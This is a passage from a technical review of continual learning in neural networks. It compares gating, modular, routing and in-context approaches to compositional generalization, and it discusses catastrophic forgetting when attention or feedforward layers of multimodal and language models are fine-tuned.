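Zhang and colleagues measured how tightly the cues are linked by counting the fewest lines needed to get from one cue to another. They recorded the longest of these paths and the average path length over all pairs of cues. Shorter paths mean tighter links. The average path length ranges from 2 to 2.64 across the 17 connected sets.

Attention networks generally did better on new tasks when the links were tighter. The correlation between average path length and generalization was −0.88 for the main concatenation network and −0.42 for the main gating network. The second correlation was not statistically significant, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the gating network's high scores throughout. Accuracy on new tasks was 84–93% for this gating network, 53–73% for the concatenation network and 35–46% for the MLP. Tighter links made no reliable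 difference to the MLP on this measure.

The MLP retained more from connected sets than from disconnected ones, but among the connected sets it retained less when the links were tighter. The correlation between path length and stability was 0.76. Zhang and colleagues attribute this second result to interference, because tighter sets share more components, and a network that cannot select among them changes components that old tasks still need.

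This explanation is plausible, but path length is not a direct measure of how much old and new tasks share. Only one connected set has an average path length of 2, and it looks like this:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | old | old | old | old |
| S2 | old | old | new | new |
| S3 | old | new | new | new |
| S4 | old | new | new | new |

The old tasks in the tightest set have a lot in common, since seven of the eight use S1 or M1, but no new task uses either cue. Zhang and colleagues describe the second phase as containing all eight remaining tasks in one place and four in another. With all eight, only 20 of the 64 possible pairs of an old and a new task share a cue, compared with 30 in the most loosely linked of the connected sets. If shared cues between old and new tasks were the main cause of forgetting, the tightest set should have shown less forgetting.

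The missing cues suggest another explanation. In the second phase, the correct response never uses finger M1, so training keeps lowering the output for that finger, which half of the old tasks require. The problem is worse in the disconnected set without M3 and M4, because all the old tasks use M1 or M2 and none of the new ones do. The MLP's lowest accuracy on old tasks, 1%, probably comes from this set. The same cause could therefore explain both results. An MLP may lose responses that it is no longer trained to produce, and a gate controlled by the motor cue could reduce this loss by switching off the activity behind one finger while the network trains on others.

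Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A fair test would compare sets that have different path lengths but use every finger equally often in their second phases. Until such a test is done, the correlation is weak evidence that tight links themselves cause forgetting in MLPs.

The improvement in the attention networks is harder to explain this way. In the tightest set, S3, S4, M3 and M4 each appear in only one training task, and four of the eight remaining tasks combine two of these rare cues. Yet the attention networks generalized better as the links became tighter, which supports the idea that they could connect rare cues through common ones.

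### Where the networks code the cues

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that the attention networks had separated the tasks into parts. They compared each hidden layer's activity in a trained task with its activity in an untrained task that differed in only one cue. If the two activity patterns had a low cosine similarity, the layer was sensitive to that cue.

In the richer sets, one half of the gating network's cue layer came to respond mainly to the sensory cue and the other half mainly to the motor cue, while the later layers responded little to either. The concatenation network had a weaker version of this pattern. In the MLP, sensitivity to the two cues was spread across the layers, and no layer responded to only one cue.

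The architecture accounts for part of this. Only the attention networks have a layer that receives cues and nothing else, and its two halves feed different stages by design. But training determined which half carried which cue, because the wiring did not require the early stage to receive the sensory cue.

The low sensitivity of the later layers is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' measure averages a layer's activity over all the stimuli before comparing the two tasks. A hidden unit that was active for red stimuli in the colour task and for triangles in the shape task would have changed its function completely, but its average activity would be the same in both tasks, because half the stimuli are red and half are triangles. The networks also used sigmoid units, whose activity is always positive, which raises the similarity between any two patterns.

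Separate codes for the cues also did not explain why connected sets gave better results, because sensitivity was almost the same in connected and disconnected sets, although accuracy was very different. Zhang and colleagues conclude that richness helps networks form separate codes, whereas connections determine whether networks can reuse them. In the ring finger example, a network can represent every cue separately and still have learned conflicting codes for "left".

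### How much of the benefit comes from attention

Unlike the MLPs, the attention networks have a separate pathway for the cues, and the gating networks also multiply activity. The concatenation network has the pathway without the explicit multiplication, so its results help separate the effects of the two. In the connected sets with eight tasks, it generalized better than the MLP and worse than the gating network. A separate pathway that enters at two stages therefore seems to help on its own, and multiplication adds to the benefit. A more complete comparison would include an MLP that received the cues again at the later stage without first processing them separately.

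The size of the concatenation network's advantage is uncertain. In *Leveraging Multi-task Structure for Cognitive Flexibility*, a shorter, earlier report on the same 4 × 4 tasks, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2025) found that this network reached 83–98% accuracy on new tasks in connected sets, and they described all the attention networks as similar. In the later, fuller study, the same type of network scored 53–73%, and gating was clearly better. The attention networks outperformed the MLP in both reports, but only the later one supports a special role for multiplication.

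Their attention also differs from the self-attention in a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Self-attention compares representations of different parts of the input, such as words, and this comparison determines how much information passes between them. The cue tasks present one stimulus at a time, and the multipliers depend only on the cues. The results are therefore evidence about selecting features by task, and they do not show which layers of a language model are safer to train.

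A feedforward network can select hidden units by task without a separate attention module. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a network in which some input units signal the current task. Its hidden units output zero whenever their total input is negative, so a strong negative weight from a task unit can switch them off throughout that task. When the network trained on two tasks in alternation, it learned to assign different hidden units to each. When it trained on one task after the other, it forgot the first. The researchers then set the weights from the task units by hand, so that these units excited each hidden unit in one task and inhibited it in the other. With this change, the network no longer forgot the first task.

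Zhang and colleagues' MLPs could in principle have done the same, although their sigmoid units cannot switch off completely. A layer designed for gating mainly helps gradient descent find such a solution. Someone who knows the tasks in advance can build the solution by hand.

Gating, which switches different hidden units on and off for each task, may not protect a longer series of tasks by itself. The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) reports that gating performs poorly alone and works best with a method that makes important weights harder to change, similar to elastic weight consolidation. One likely reason is that the groups of active units overlap, so several tasks can still change some of the same weights.

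Giving each task its own gate also leaves new combinations of cues without a gate. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by computing the gates from the cues, so a new pair of cues gets a gate built from familiar parts.

### Finding gates from a few examples

Another way to get a gate for a new combination is to infer it from a few examples of the task. In *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*, Njupoun, Richards and colleagues (2026) use layers that contain several subnetworks side by side. All tasks share the subnetworks' weights. Each unit in a subnetwork has its own gate, a number that multiplies the unit's output before the layer adds the subnetworks' outputs together.

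The method first calculates a target for each layer, meaning the activity that would have brought the final output closer to the right answer. It then chooses each gate to fit these targets while holding the weights fixed:

gate = sign(b) × max(|b| − α, 0) / a

Here a is the average squared output of the unit, and b is the average product of that output with the part of the target that the other subnetworks have not yet explained. If a = 1, b = 0.6 and the threshold α = 0.1, the gate is 0.5. If b is 0.05, the unit contributes too little and the gate closes completely.

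After setting the gates, the method trains the shared weights on other examples of the same task. A unit's gate also multiplies the gradient for its incoming weights, so those weights do not change when the gate is zero. However, weights that an old and a new task both use can still change.

For the final test, Njupoun and colleagues freeze the shared weights and recalculate only the gates. For example, a network that has learned to distinguish the digit 3 from 4, and 5 from 6, might then have to distinguish 3 from 6. The researchers report that their networks retained old tasks well and adapted to new combinations, and that related tasks led to similar gates. Because the weights are frozen, success on a new combination shows that the network already had useful parts to recombine.

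This test is easier in one respect than the one Zhang and colleagues used, because the network gets labelled examples of the new task. It also gets labelled examples of the old tasks, because the method infers the gates again for every test. High accuracy on an old task therefore shows that the shared weights still contain what the task needs, but the network might not be able to perform the task without being given examples again.

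### Larger feedforward networks

The MLPs may have generalized poorly partly because the experiment was small. Zhang and colleagues used small networks and at most twelve training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues tested much larger MLPs on families of thousands of possible tasks, and also supplied the input and the task description together at the first layer.

In the main experiments, each task is a small network whose first-layer weights are a weighted sum of a few matrices, called modules, from a fixed collection. With 16 modules in the collection and up to three in each task, large MLPs predicted the answers to new combinations almost perfectly. The proportion of variance they explained was 1.00 when the task description listed the modules directly or in words, and 0.95 to 0.98 when it specified them less directly.

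Performance improved with more training tasks and with larger networks. The benefit of larger networks is surprising, because they can also memorize more combinations. But the network size needed to memorize every task grows exponentially with the number of modules per task. Redhardt and colleagues prove that an MLP can represent the general solution with a number of hidden units that grows only linearly with the number of modules. The proof does not guarantee that gradient descent will find this solution, though in their experiments it often did.

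The choice of training tasks still mattered for these large networks. They failed when a module never appeared in training and did worse when the set of training tasks was disconnected. They also generalized less well when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than MLPs, which suggests that attention makes it easier to learn reusable parts but is not essential.

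A linear classifier could identify the current task's modules from the hidden activity of the networks that generalized, but this information had faded in the deeper layers of those that did not, even when the modules were listed separately in the input. A network may therefore not keep cues separate even if they are separate at the input, which fits the mixed coding that Zhang and colleagues found in their MLPs.

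Redhardt and colleagues mixed all their training tasks, so their experiments do not show whether a large MLP could still perform its old tasks while learning new combinations one after another. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) tests this harder requirement in simulated robots that learn to predict the effects of their actions. Each series of tasks ends with one that combines the skills learned before it. No conventional method for continual learning could reuse the earlier skills without forgetting, and each traded off reuse against retention. The methods struggled most when the final task recombined both what the robot saw and what it had to do.

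## Keeping reusable components apart from the way they are combined

When a network gets a new combination of familiar parts wrong, the error may come from the parts or from how the network combines them. Ordinary gradient descent changes both at once, and it tends to change them most at the start, before the network has learned which parts the task needs. Several designs therefore train the combination separately, so that the shared parts change late, only a little, or not at all.

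### Learning the combination before the modules

Mendez and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, built networks from a few single-layer modules that all tasks share. Every task has its own mixing weights, which determine how much each module contributes at each depth. The first depth might output 0.7 times the output of module 2 plus 0.3 times that of module 4, and the next depth applies the modules to that result in different proportions. If each task used just one module at each of four depths, four modules would allow 4⁴ = 256 different networks.

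The network first learns four tasks together, using fixed random arrangements of the modules, so that each module becomes usable in several places. Each later task gets 100 passes through its data. For the first 99, the modules stay frozen and only the task's own weights change. In the last pass, the mixing weights stay fixed and the modules train with plain gradient descent, elastic weight consolidation, or replay. A second version of the method also tries one new module per task and keeps it only if accuracy on held-out validation data improves by at least 5% in relative terms.

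Mendez and Eaton compared this schedule with two alternatives. One trained the same modules and the mixing weights together for all 100 passes. The other was a single network without modules, with a separate output layer for each task. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence, after training with plain gradient descent and no protection for old tasks.

| Tasks | Combination first, four modules | Combination first, modules added | Modules and combination together | Single network |
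|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs of handwritten digits | 96.5% | 97.3% | 67.4% | 64.4% |
| 10 pairs of clothing items | 95.9% | 96.4% | 69.2% | 67.0% |
| 20 sets of bird species | 74.5% | 73.0% | 65.1% | 49.1% |
| 20 sets of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 54.8% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 36.6% |
| 50 alphabets | 68.9% | 69.4% | 63.1% | 68.9% |

On the digits, having modules raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points when everything trained together. Learning the combination before changing the modules raised it by another 29 points. The first-order rule suggests that this order helps because the network has already removed much of its error on the new task by the time the modules can change. Ramasesh and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect when they trained new output weights before the rest of a network.

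However, the modules also trained for one pass instead of 100, and any network forgets less if its shared weights barely train. The comparison does not separate these two causes. In a further experiment with replay, Mendez and Eaton let the modules train more often. Rare updates generally worked best, but on digits and clothing every schedule they tried still beat the alternatives.

The last pass is useful. Accuracy on the digits was 84.1% with four modules that never changed after the first four tasks. It reached 99.1% when the old modules stayed frozen and the network could add new ones, but the network then added a module for every later task.

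The single network did better when it could replay a few old examples, reaching 91.2% on the digits against 96.5% for the four modules. With replay or elastic weight consolidation, it beat the modules on one problem, predicting exam scores in 139 schools. Mendez and Eaton think those tasks were similar enough for one model to fit them all. Modules helped most when the tasks had little in common. In a sequence that mixed digits, clothing and birds, the single network with replay scored 7.1% on the bird tasks, below the 10% expected from guessing, while the network that could add modules scored 74.2%.

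### Inferring the stages of a task

The mixing weights in these experiments stay the same throughout a task, but some tasks need different computations at different moments. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (Shan, Sun and Duncker, 2025) studies six such tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network waits, sees a direction, remembers it after it disappears, and then responds in that direction. Another has the same stages, but the network must respond in the opposite direction. Each task is a sequence of stages, many of which occur in more than one task.

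Their "what" system is a statistical model of these sequences. In this model, a task is in one hidden stage at each moment, and the next stage depends only on the current one and the task. The inputs and correct outputs depend on the stage and on a variable that stays constant within a trial, such as the direction shown. After each trial, the system estimates how probable each stage was at each moment. It then updates running estimates of what each stage looks like and which stages follow which, and creates a new stage when no known one fits. These estimates summarize the earlier trials, so learning a new task's structure did not erase an old one's.

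The "how" system is a recurrent network, which passes its hidden activity from one moment to the next. Each stage has its own small set of weights, and the network mixes them according to the probabilities from the "what" system:

recurrent weights at time t = Σ_z p_t(z) × U_z V_zᵀ

Here p_t(z) is the probability of stage z at time t, and U_z and V_z are two narrow matrices whose product gives the weights for that stage. The network mixes its input and output weights in the same way. If stage 3 has a probability of 0.9 and stage 5 a probability of 0.1, the network uses 0.9 times the stage 3 weights plus 0.1 times the stage 5 weights.

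A stage that is almost certainly absent keeps its weights almost unchanged, like a unit behind a closed gate. When two tasks share a stage, both train its weights, and the design does nothing to protect those weights. It relies on the stage having to perform the same computation in both tasks.

Shan and colleagues trained the system on the six tasks one after another, without returning to earlier ones. It kept performing well on all of them, whatever the order. An ordinary recurrent network forgot quickly, even though it had about twice as many adjustable weights, and elastic weight consolidation did not prevent this. A method that keeps weight changes out of directions used by earlier tasks reduced forgetting but made each new task harder to learn. A network whose weights came from a second network, with a penalty for changing the weights of old tasks, also forgot some of the early tasks.

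The most informative comparison was with a similar network in which a second network produced the signals that scaled the separate sets of weights. Gradient descent trained the weights and the second network together, and the model soon forgot its earlier tasks. Mendez and Eaton's modules had also forgotten a lot under joint training. Dividing a network into components is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if every new error can change both the components and their selection.

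Shared stages also produced transfer. The network learned nearly every task faster after another task than from scratch, although the memory tasks sometimes ended with a slightly higher error when they followed a task with few stages in common. If training on a task stopped early, the error on that task kept falling while the network learned another task that shared stages with it. This is positive backward transfer, which the method of restricted directions did not show.

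In a final experiment, the system learned three tasks that together contained every stage of a fourth. Shan and colleagues then froze the recurrent network and let only the "what" system learn. The system reached about 83% accuracy on the fourth task after 40 trials. Three of the comparison methods, in which all the weights could change, reached 53% to 64% after 512 trials.

These tests suit the method well, because the tasks consist of discrete stages, as the "what" system assumes. The system also receives a label for each task. In some tasks it needs the label to know whether to respond towards a remembered direction or away from it, since the inputs look the same in both cases. It also can't tell two stages apart if their inputs and correct outputs match. For example, it merged waiting for a stimulus with remembering one, which did no obvious harm here but could cause harm if the two stages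 needed different weights.

It can also divide tasks too finely. It treats responding towards a remembered direction and responding away from it as separate stages, but networks trained on many tasks at once may use one response stage for both.

### Routing information between blocks

Mendez and Eaton's mixing weights are specific to a task. A network can also route information differently for each input, and in *Block-Operations*, Dietz and Klakow (2024) tested whether this reduces interference. They divided the activity in each layer into blocks of equal size. A small feedforward network takes all the blocks as input and computes weights for averaging them into new ones. If one weight is close to 1, the layer copies that block to a new position. A gate then determines whether to pass each block on unchanged or replace it with the output of another feedforward network.

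To test interference, Dietz and Klakow trained networks to add and multiply single digits, keeping only the last digit of the answer. The first phase included all the additions but only some of the multiplications. The second phase reversed this, and after 2,000 further steps they tested the networks on the additions that had been dropped from training.

| Accuracy at which the second phase began | Feedforward network | Routing by averaging | Routing by picking one block |
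|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 12.3% | 25.9% | 20.8% |
| 100% | 35.0% | 43.4% | 39.5% |

Routing reduced the loss, but more than half of the answers were still wrong in every case. Some of the benefit came from averaging rather than routing, because averaging ignores the order of the blocks, and order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication either. When the network had to pick a single block, which removes this advantage, the gain over the feedforward network was much smaller. The gap also narrowed in larger networks, and the largest feedforward networks were slightly ahead when the second phase began only after they had fully learned the first.

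Dietz and Klakow did not include a transformer in this test, so it doesn't show whether self-attention would have protected the additions equally well. They did compare transformers with the other networks on generalization. In one task, each step updated one of five variables by a conditional rule, and the networks trained only on examples with exactly two steps. The five best models of each kind all did well on four, six or eight steps. Only the routing networks had learned the single step from which longer sequences are built. They scored 100% on odd numbers of steps, compared with 19% for the feedforward networks and 10% for the transformers.

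However, the routing networks took time to learn to route. On images of digits cut into strips and rearranged, they were the least accurate after 25,000 training steps, at 94.5%, compared with 97.5% for transformers. By 250,000 steps, they had overtaken the transformers, at 98.5% compared with 97.7%. The routing weights could also become so extreme that the gradient vanished and the network stopped improving, so Dietz and Klakow added a penalty to prevent this.

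### Learning a rule from examples in the input

A transformer can also learn a new combination from examples in its input, without changing any weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call ordinary training in-weight learning. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) compared the two on a task that an earlier study had given to people.

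Each of 25 coloured animals has a place on a five-by-five grid. The colour determines one coordinate and the animal the other. Learners see nine colour-animal pairs, one full row and one full column, and have to work out the rest. Someone who knows where the blue elephant and the red alligator belong can place the blue alligator. In blocked practice, learners see the whole row before the whole column or the other way round, and in interleaved practice they see the nine pairs in random order. Blocked practice helped people generalize to the new pairs, with 47 of 58 doing so compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved practice.

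Russin and colleagues trained a transformer on 12,000 such grids, each with a different arrangement, so that it could learn a new grid in context. They then froze its weights and gave it the nine examples from an unfamiliar grid. For comparison, they trained randomly initialized transformers on a single grid in the ordinary way.

| Type of learning | Pairs tested | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
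| In weights, ordinary grid | the nine studied pairs | 44.6% | 100% |
| In context, ordinary grid | new pairs | 100% | 23.3% |
| In context, rotated grid | new pairs | 0.4% | 0.2% |

When the networks learned in their weights, they forgot the first block while learning the second, much as McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot the ones addition facts. Interleaving the examples prevented this, but the networks still did poorly on new pairs. In-context learning worked better with blocked examples than with interleaved ones, and with blocked examples the networks combined the parts correctly.

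That preference and the ability to find the rule both came from the earlier training, in which all 12,000 grids had used blocked examples. The network failed almost completely on rotated grids, where changing either the colour or the animal changes both coordinates. When Russin and colleagues trained a network on rotated grids instead, it handled new rotated grids well but did poorly on ordinary ones. In-context learning therefore depends on earlier training that covers the kind of combination the network will face.

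Training on ordinary text can be enough for the simpler rule. Russin and colleagues also tested two older language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, without training them specially for this task. Llama 2 placed 94% of the animals correctly with blocked examples and 83% with interleaved ones. GPT-3.5 placed 96% and 79% correctly, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers tested GPT-3.5 less. On rotated grids, Llama 2 got about 24% right and GPT-3.5 almost none.

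"Blocked" can describe the order of the examples in the input or the order of the weight updates, and only the order of the updates matters for overwriting. Russin and colleagues separated the two by letting the pretrained network's weights change as well. When the examples in the input were blocked but the updates were interleaved, the network generalized well and did not forget. It forgot when it made large errors and the updates were blocked.

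### What in-context learning leaves unsolved

In-context learning cannot overwrite weights because the examples change only the network's hidden activity. When the examples are removed from the input, the network returns to its previous state. Even if the weights can change, good in-context answers leave little error to correct, so the weights change very little.

This also means that the network stores little of what it has just learned. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, the later version of their study, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) blocked attention to each example with a certain probability to make the examples harder to use. The more often they blocked attention, the more errors the network made and the more its weights changed. It learned more slowly and generalized less well from a few examples, but it recalled the studied items better when the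 examples were no longer in the input. Russin and colleagues point to a similar trade-off in people, who learn more slowly when they have to hold more in mind but remember the material better afterwards.

Tasks in the same input can also interfere with each other without any overwriting. *When Context Sticks* (2026) gave models examples of a linear function followed by examples of a quadratic one. Longer runs of linear examples led to larger errors on the quadratic function. Adding quadratic examples reduced these errors, though each one helped less than the one before. The effect also occurred when the quadratic examples came first.

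A longer input does not necessarily prevent forgetting. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) traces the forgetting mathematically to how the model weights the tasks in its input relative to one another. More examples reduce the random error in the model's estimate of each task, but they don't remove the systematic error caused by the other tasks. In this analysis, later tasks interfere more with an earlier task when they resemble it.

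The ability to learn in context can also be overwritten, because it is stored in the weights. In *When Context Sticks*, models trained on one type of function and then another catastrophically forgot the first. The forgetting was much milder when the types were mixed during training.

### Growth, selection and tasks that fit no component

If old components never change, new knowledge must be stored elsewhere. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a module for every task and keeps all the old ones unchanged. Each new module can combine the outputs of earlier modules with its own, which speeds up learning. This prevents overwriting, but the network grows with every task.

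Far fewer modules than tasks could in principle be enough, because the number of possible arrangements grows much faster than the number of modules. But Mendez and Eaton's network ended up with an average of 19 modules for the 20 photograph tasks. Only the first few modules it added were useful to several tasks, while most later ones served a single task. Mendez and Eaton describe guaranteeing slower growth as an open problem.

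More flexible selection can reduce this growth. When Mendez and Eaton computed the mixing weights from each input instead of fixing them for the whole task, about four modules were enough for the photographs. With replay, accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 58.7% for four modules with fixed mixing weights. But the selecting network needed a lot of data, and none of the versions they tried could generalize on the small bird dataset. Their networks also run every module at every depth, so with four modules the shared layers need about four times as much computation as those of an ordinary network of the same depth.

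Gated target propagation adapts to a new task by changing only its gates. This lets it recombine features the network has already learned to detect but not add missing ones, so it performs worse when the learned features do not quite suit the task. Njupoun and colleagues report 95.6% accuracy on new pairs of familiar digits and 85.1% on a task left out of training. On small photographs, the corresponding figures were 89.5% and 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

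The same method scored 97.8% on old digit tasks, compared with 30.1% for ordinary training and 45.6% for elastic weight consolidation. Part of that gap probably comes from the test. Both of the lower scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two digits, so those networks were probably choosing among all the digits they had learned. The gates were refitted for each test, so they could switch off the outputs for digits that the task didn't include.

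To add a part when necessary, a network must first detect that one is missing. Mendez and Eaton's test detects this late, because the network has to train a candidate module before the test can show whether the module helps. Shan and colleagues suggest an earlier signal, which they have not yet built into their system. If the recurrent network makes a large error in a stage that looks familiar, the "what" system may have chosen the wrong stage.

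## Teaching a large model new skills: updating attention or feedforward layers

An ordinary transformer has no modules set aside for reuse, but anyone who trains it further can still choose which weights to change. Two recent studies tested this choice. In one, training only the attention layers taught a model new skills with almost no forgetting. In the other, freezing the attention layers prevented up to 43% of the forgetting, so changes to attention evidently contributed to it. These results seem to disagree, but both can be true because the layers in a transformer build on one another's output.

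### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At each position it keeps a running sum called the residual stream, a list of numbers that starts as a code for the current token. The model passes this list through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer, and every layer adds its output to the sum.

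An attention layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions information comes from. The layer takes the inner product of the current position's query with the key of each position so far, and converts these scores into shares that add up to one. The value matrix determines what each position passes on, and the layer averages these values, weighted by the shares. The output matrix turns the average into numbers that the layer adds to the running sum. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on pairs of cues, by contrast, attention depended only on the cues.

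The feedforward layer in many recent models has three matrices:

output = W_down × (φ(W_gate × x) ⊙ (W_up × x))

Here x is the running sum after rescaling, φ is a nonlinearity, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists unit by unit. Each hidden unit has its own weights in the gate and up matrices, which determine how active it is. It also has its own column in the down matrix, which is multiplied by the unit's activity and added to the running sum. A unit with the column (0.1, −0.3) and an activity of 2 adds (0.2, −0.6).

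After the last block, the model compares the running sum h with an output embedding w_t, a list of weights for each token t in its vocabulary. The token's score is the inner product h·w_t, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_t = exp(h·w_t) / Σ_s exp(h·w_s)

Training can therefore make a token more likely in two ways, by changing what the layers write into h or by changing w_t.

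### Five skills in sequence

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught new skills to LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns an image into a series of codes, a small projector converts them into the format of the running sum, and a language model with about 7 billion weights produces the answer.

The model learned to identify birds, count objects, answer medical questions, read text in photographs and tell the time from clocks. It learned one skill at a time, making a single pass through the data for each and never returning to earlier skills. After each stage, Zhu and colleagues tested it on all five skills and on eight benchmarks outside this training, which cover charts, documents, science questions and general image understanding. They repeated this with three orders of the skills.

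The table gives average changes in percentage points. Learning is the gain on each skill right after training on it, and the last two columns measure losses at the end of the sequence. The original model averaged 43.9% on the five skills and 76.4% on the eight benchmarks.

| Part trained | Learning | Change on earlier skills | Change on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −25.9 | −27.4 |
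| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −12.7 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.5 | −23.3 |
| Attention layers | +24.9 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| Attention, without the output matrix | +14.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Feedforward layers | +31.1 | −19.5 | −15.7 |
| Feedforward, gate and up only | +30.5 | −4.2 | −2.1 |

Training only the attention layers gave about four fifths of the learning with almost no drop in benchmark scores. Training only the gate and up matrices in the feedforward layers gave nearly all of the learning with a slightly larger drop.

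The number of trained weights does not explain these differences. The attention layers have 0.8 billion weights and the feedforward layers 5.7 billion, but training only the gate and up matrices, which have 3.8 billion, caused little forgetting. Training the vision encoder, which has only 0.4 billion, caused much more.

Learning less does not fully explain why the safer methods forgot less. When the skills were taught in one order, the model reached 71.5% on counting whether the whole feedforward layers or only their gate and up matrices were trained, but its benchmark average was 72.2% in the first case and 76.3% in the second. The model did learn less from attention training on some skills. When Zhu and colleagues taught each skill separately to the original model, attention training raised accuracy by 56 points on clocks and 14 on medical questions, compared with 73 and 27 for feedforward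 training.

Freezing the down matrix removes an easy way to change a feedforward layer's output for many inputs at once. If training changes a column in the down matrix, the corresponding hidden unit adds something different to the output whenever it is active. With that column frozen, training can only change when the unit is active and how strongly. The layer can almost certainly still produce any output by mixing the frozen columns differently, because it has 18,944 hidden units but adds only 3,584 numbers to the running sum.

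### A shift towards the words of the new task

Zhu and colleagues noticed early on that training the attention layers caused little forgetting and that some lost abilities came back during later training. To explain both, they proposed that much of the forgetting was a shift in the model's output. A model that learns to count can improve partly by making numbers more likely in general, which harms tasks whose answers are not numbers.

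They tested this with a counting probe. The model wrote captions for 100 ordinary images, and at each position in a caption they recorded the highest probability it gave to any of 38 number tokens. They averaged these values. For example, a four-token caption with highest probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.90 and 0.03 would score 0.24.

As the model learned to count, this score rose sharply when training updated the whole language model or the whole feedforward layers, and stayed near its original level when training updated only attention. Across methods and training steps, models with higher scores tended to do worse on the eight benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.84. The captions also shifted towards counting. After feedforward training, the model described a picture of footwear as "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It still recognised the boots and their colours, but it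 answered a request for a description as if it had been asked to count.

To find where the shift arose, Zhu and colleagues measured how much each layer's altered output changed the token scores. Feedforward layers changed the scores more than attention layers did, often more than twice as much in the later blocks. Most of the change came from the last four or five of the 28 blocks. When they froze the last five blocks, the model learned about as well as when they trained every block, and it forgot much less. Ramasesh and colleagues had also found that forgetting in image classifiers came mainly from the layers near the output.

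A correlation with number tokens does not prove that the output shift caused the losses, but another experiment supports this more directly. Zhu and colleagues trained the feedforward layers with an added penalty for moving away from the previous model's output probabilities on the new task's examples. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_t p_old(t) × log(p_old(t) / p_new(t))

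The KL divergence between the old and new models' output probabilities is zero when the probabilities are equal. If the old model gave two answers 50% each and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. When the skills were taught in one particular order, penalizing this divergence raised the final benchmark average from 72.8% to 75.9%, while the average on the five skills fell only from 72.0% to 71.0%. Limiting the output shift therefore prevented most of the forgetting, without any examples of the old tasks.

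### Abilities that return during later training

The benchmark average fell and then partly recovered as the model learned more skills. When the whole language model was trained, the average was 76.3% after birds and 66.4% after counting. It rose to 74.3% after the medical questions, although that training included none of the eight benchmarks. The score on the counting probe rose and fell over the same stages. Medical answers are more varied than numbers, so learning them probably reversed much of the shift towards numbers. Performance also recovered in another skill order, when training on birds followed counting.

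The most extreme case was LLaVA-NeXT, an older model of the same kind. When Zhu and colleagues trained its vision encoder and projector on birds, its benchmark average fell from 59.8% to 8.2%, and it fell further to 2.3% after training on counting. Training on medical questions then raised it to 44.7%, and training on text in photographs raised it to 55.0%. The model probably hadn't lost the knowledge behind these answers, since it is unlikely to have relearned it from one pass through about 20,000 medical questions.

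This recovery makes the totals in the first table harder to interpret, because losses measured at the end of a sequence depend on which skill came last. For the whole language model, the average benchmark loss over the three orders was 23.3 points. The order that ended with clocks lost 9.5 points, so the other two must have averaged about 30. Training on one more task might have reversed some of that loss.

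Attention training can also cause temporary losses. In LLaVA-NeXT, it raised counting accuracy to 60.5%. That accuracy fell to 9.9% after the model learned to read text in photographs, then recovered to 54.7% after it learned to read clocks. The model lost 7.7 points on the eight benchmarks, much more than LLaVA-OneVision did but far less than the 35.9 points lost when the whole language model was trained.

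### Freezing one part at a time

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained every part of a language model, then repeated the training with one part frozen to see how much less it forgot. The models had between 0.4 and 1.4 billion weights and learned to follow instructions from either Alpaca, a set of English examples, or KoAlpaca, a Korean set. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on ordinary English text, computer code and mathematics.

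| Model and new data | Forgetting prevented by freezing attention | Effect on learning | Forgetting prevented by freezing feedforward layers | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, English | 16.0% | −1.0% | 27.9% | −5.8% |
| Pythia-410M, Korean | 42.7% | −0.7% | 8.2% | −23.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B, English | 7.0% | −0.5% | 39.7% | −3.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B, Korean | 30.2% | +0.4% | 47.8% | −16.3% |
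| Qwen2.5-0.5B, English | 17.2% | −1.5% | 44.8% | −15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Korean | 15.5% | +0.1% | 26.1% | −26.3% |

Freezing the feedforward layers prevented more forgetting than freezing attention in five of the six cases, but it always reduced learning, sometimes by a quarter. Freezing attention had almost no effect on learning. In the sixth case, the smaller Pythia model on Korean, freezing attention prevented five times as much forgetting as freezing the feedforward layers.

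This last result and the finding that attention is the safe part to train can both hold, because the two experiments test different things. Training only attention tests whether attention can learn a skill safely while the rest of the model stays fixed. Freezing only attention tests whether the damage depends on changes to attention while the rest of the model is changing too. Suppose the damage occurs because attention starts to pass on a new signal and a feedforward layer learns to write a strong response to it. Training only attention would do little harm, because the old feedforward layer hardly responds to the new signal. Freezing attention would also prevent the harm, because the feedforward layer would never receive that signal.

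Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that such combined effects are common. They kept the token embeddings fixed, so training only the feedforward layers amounts to freezing attention and training the rest of the language model.

| Model | Benchmark change, whole language model | Attention only | Feedforward only |
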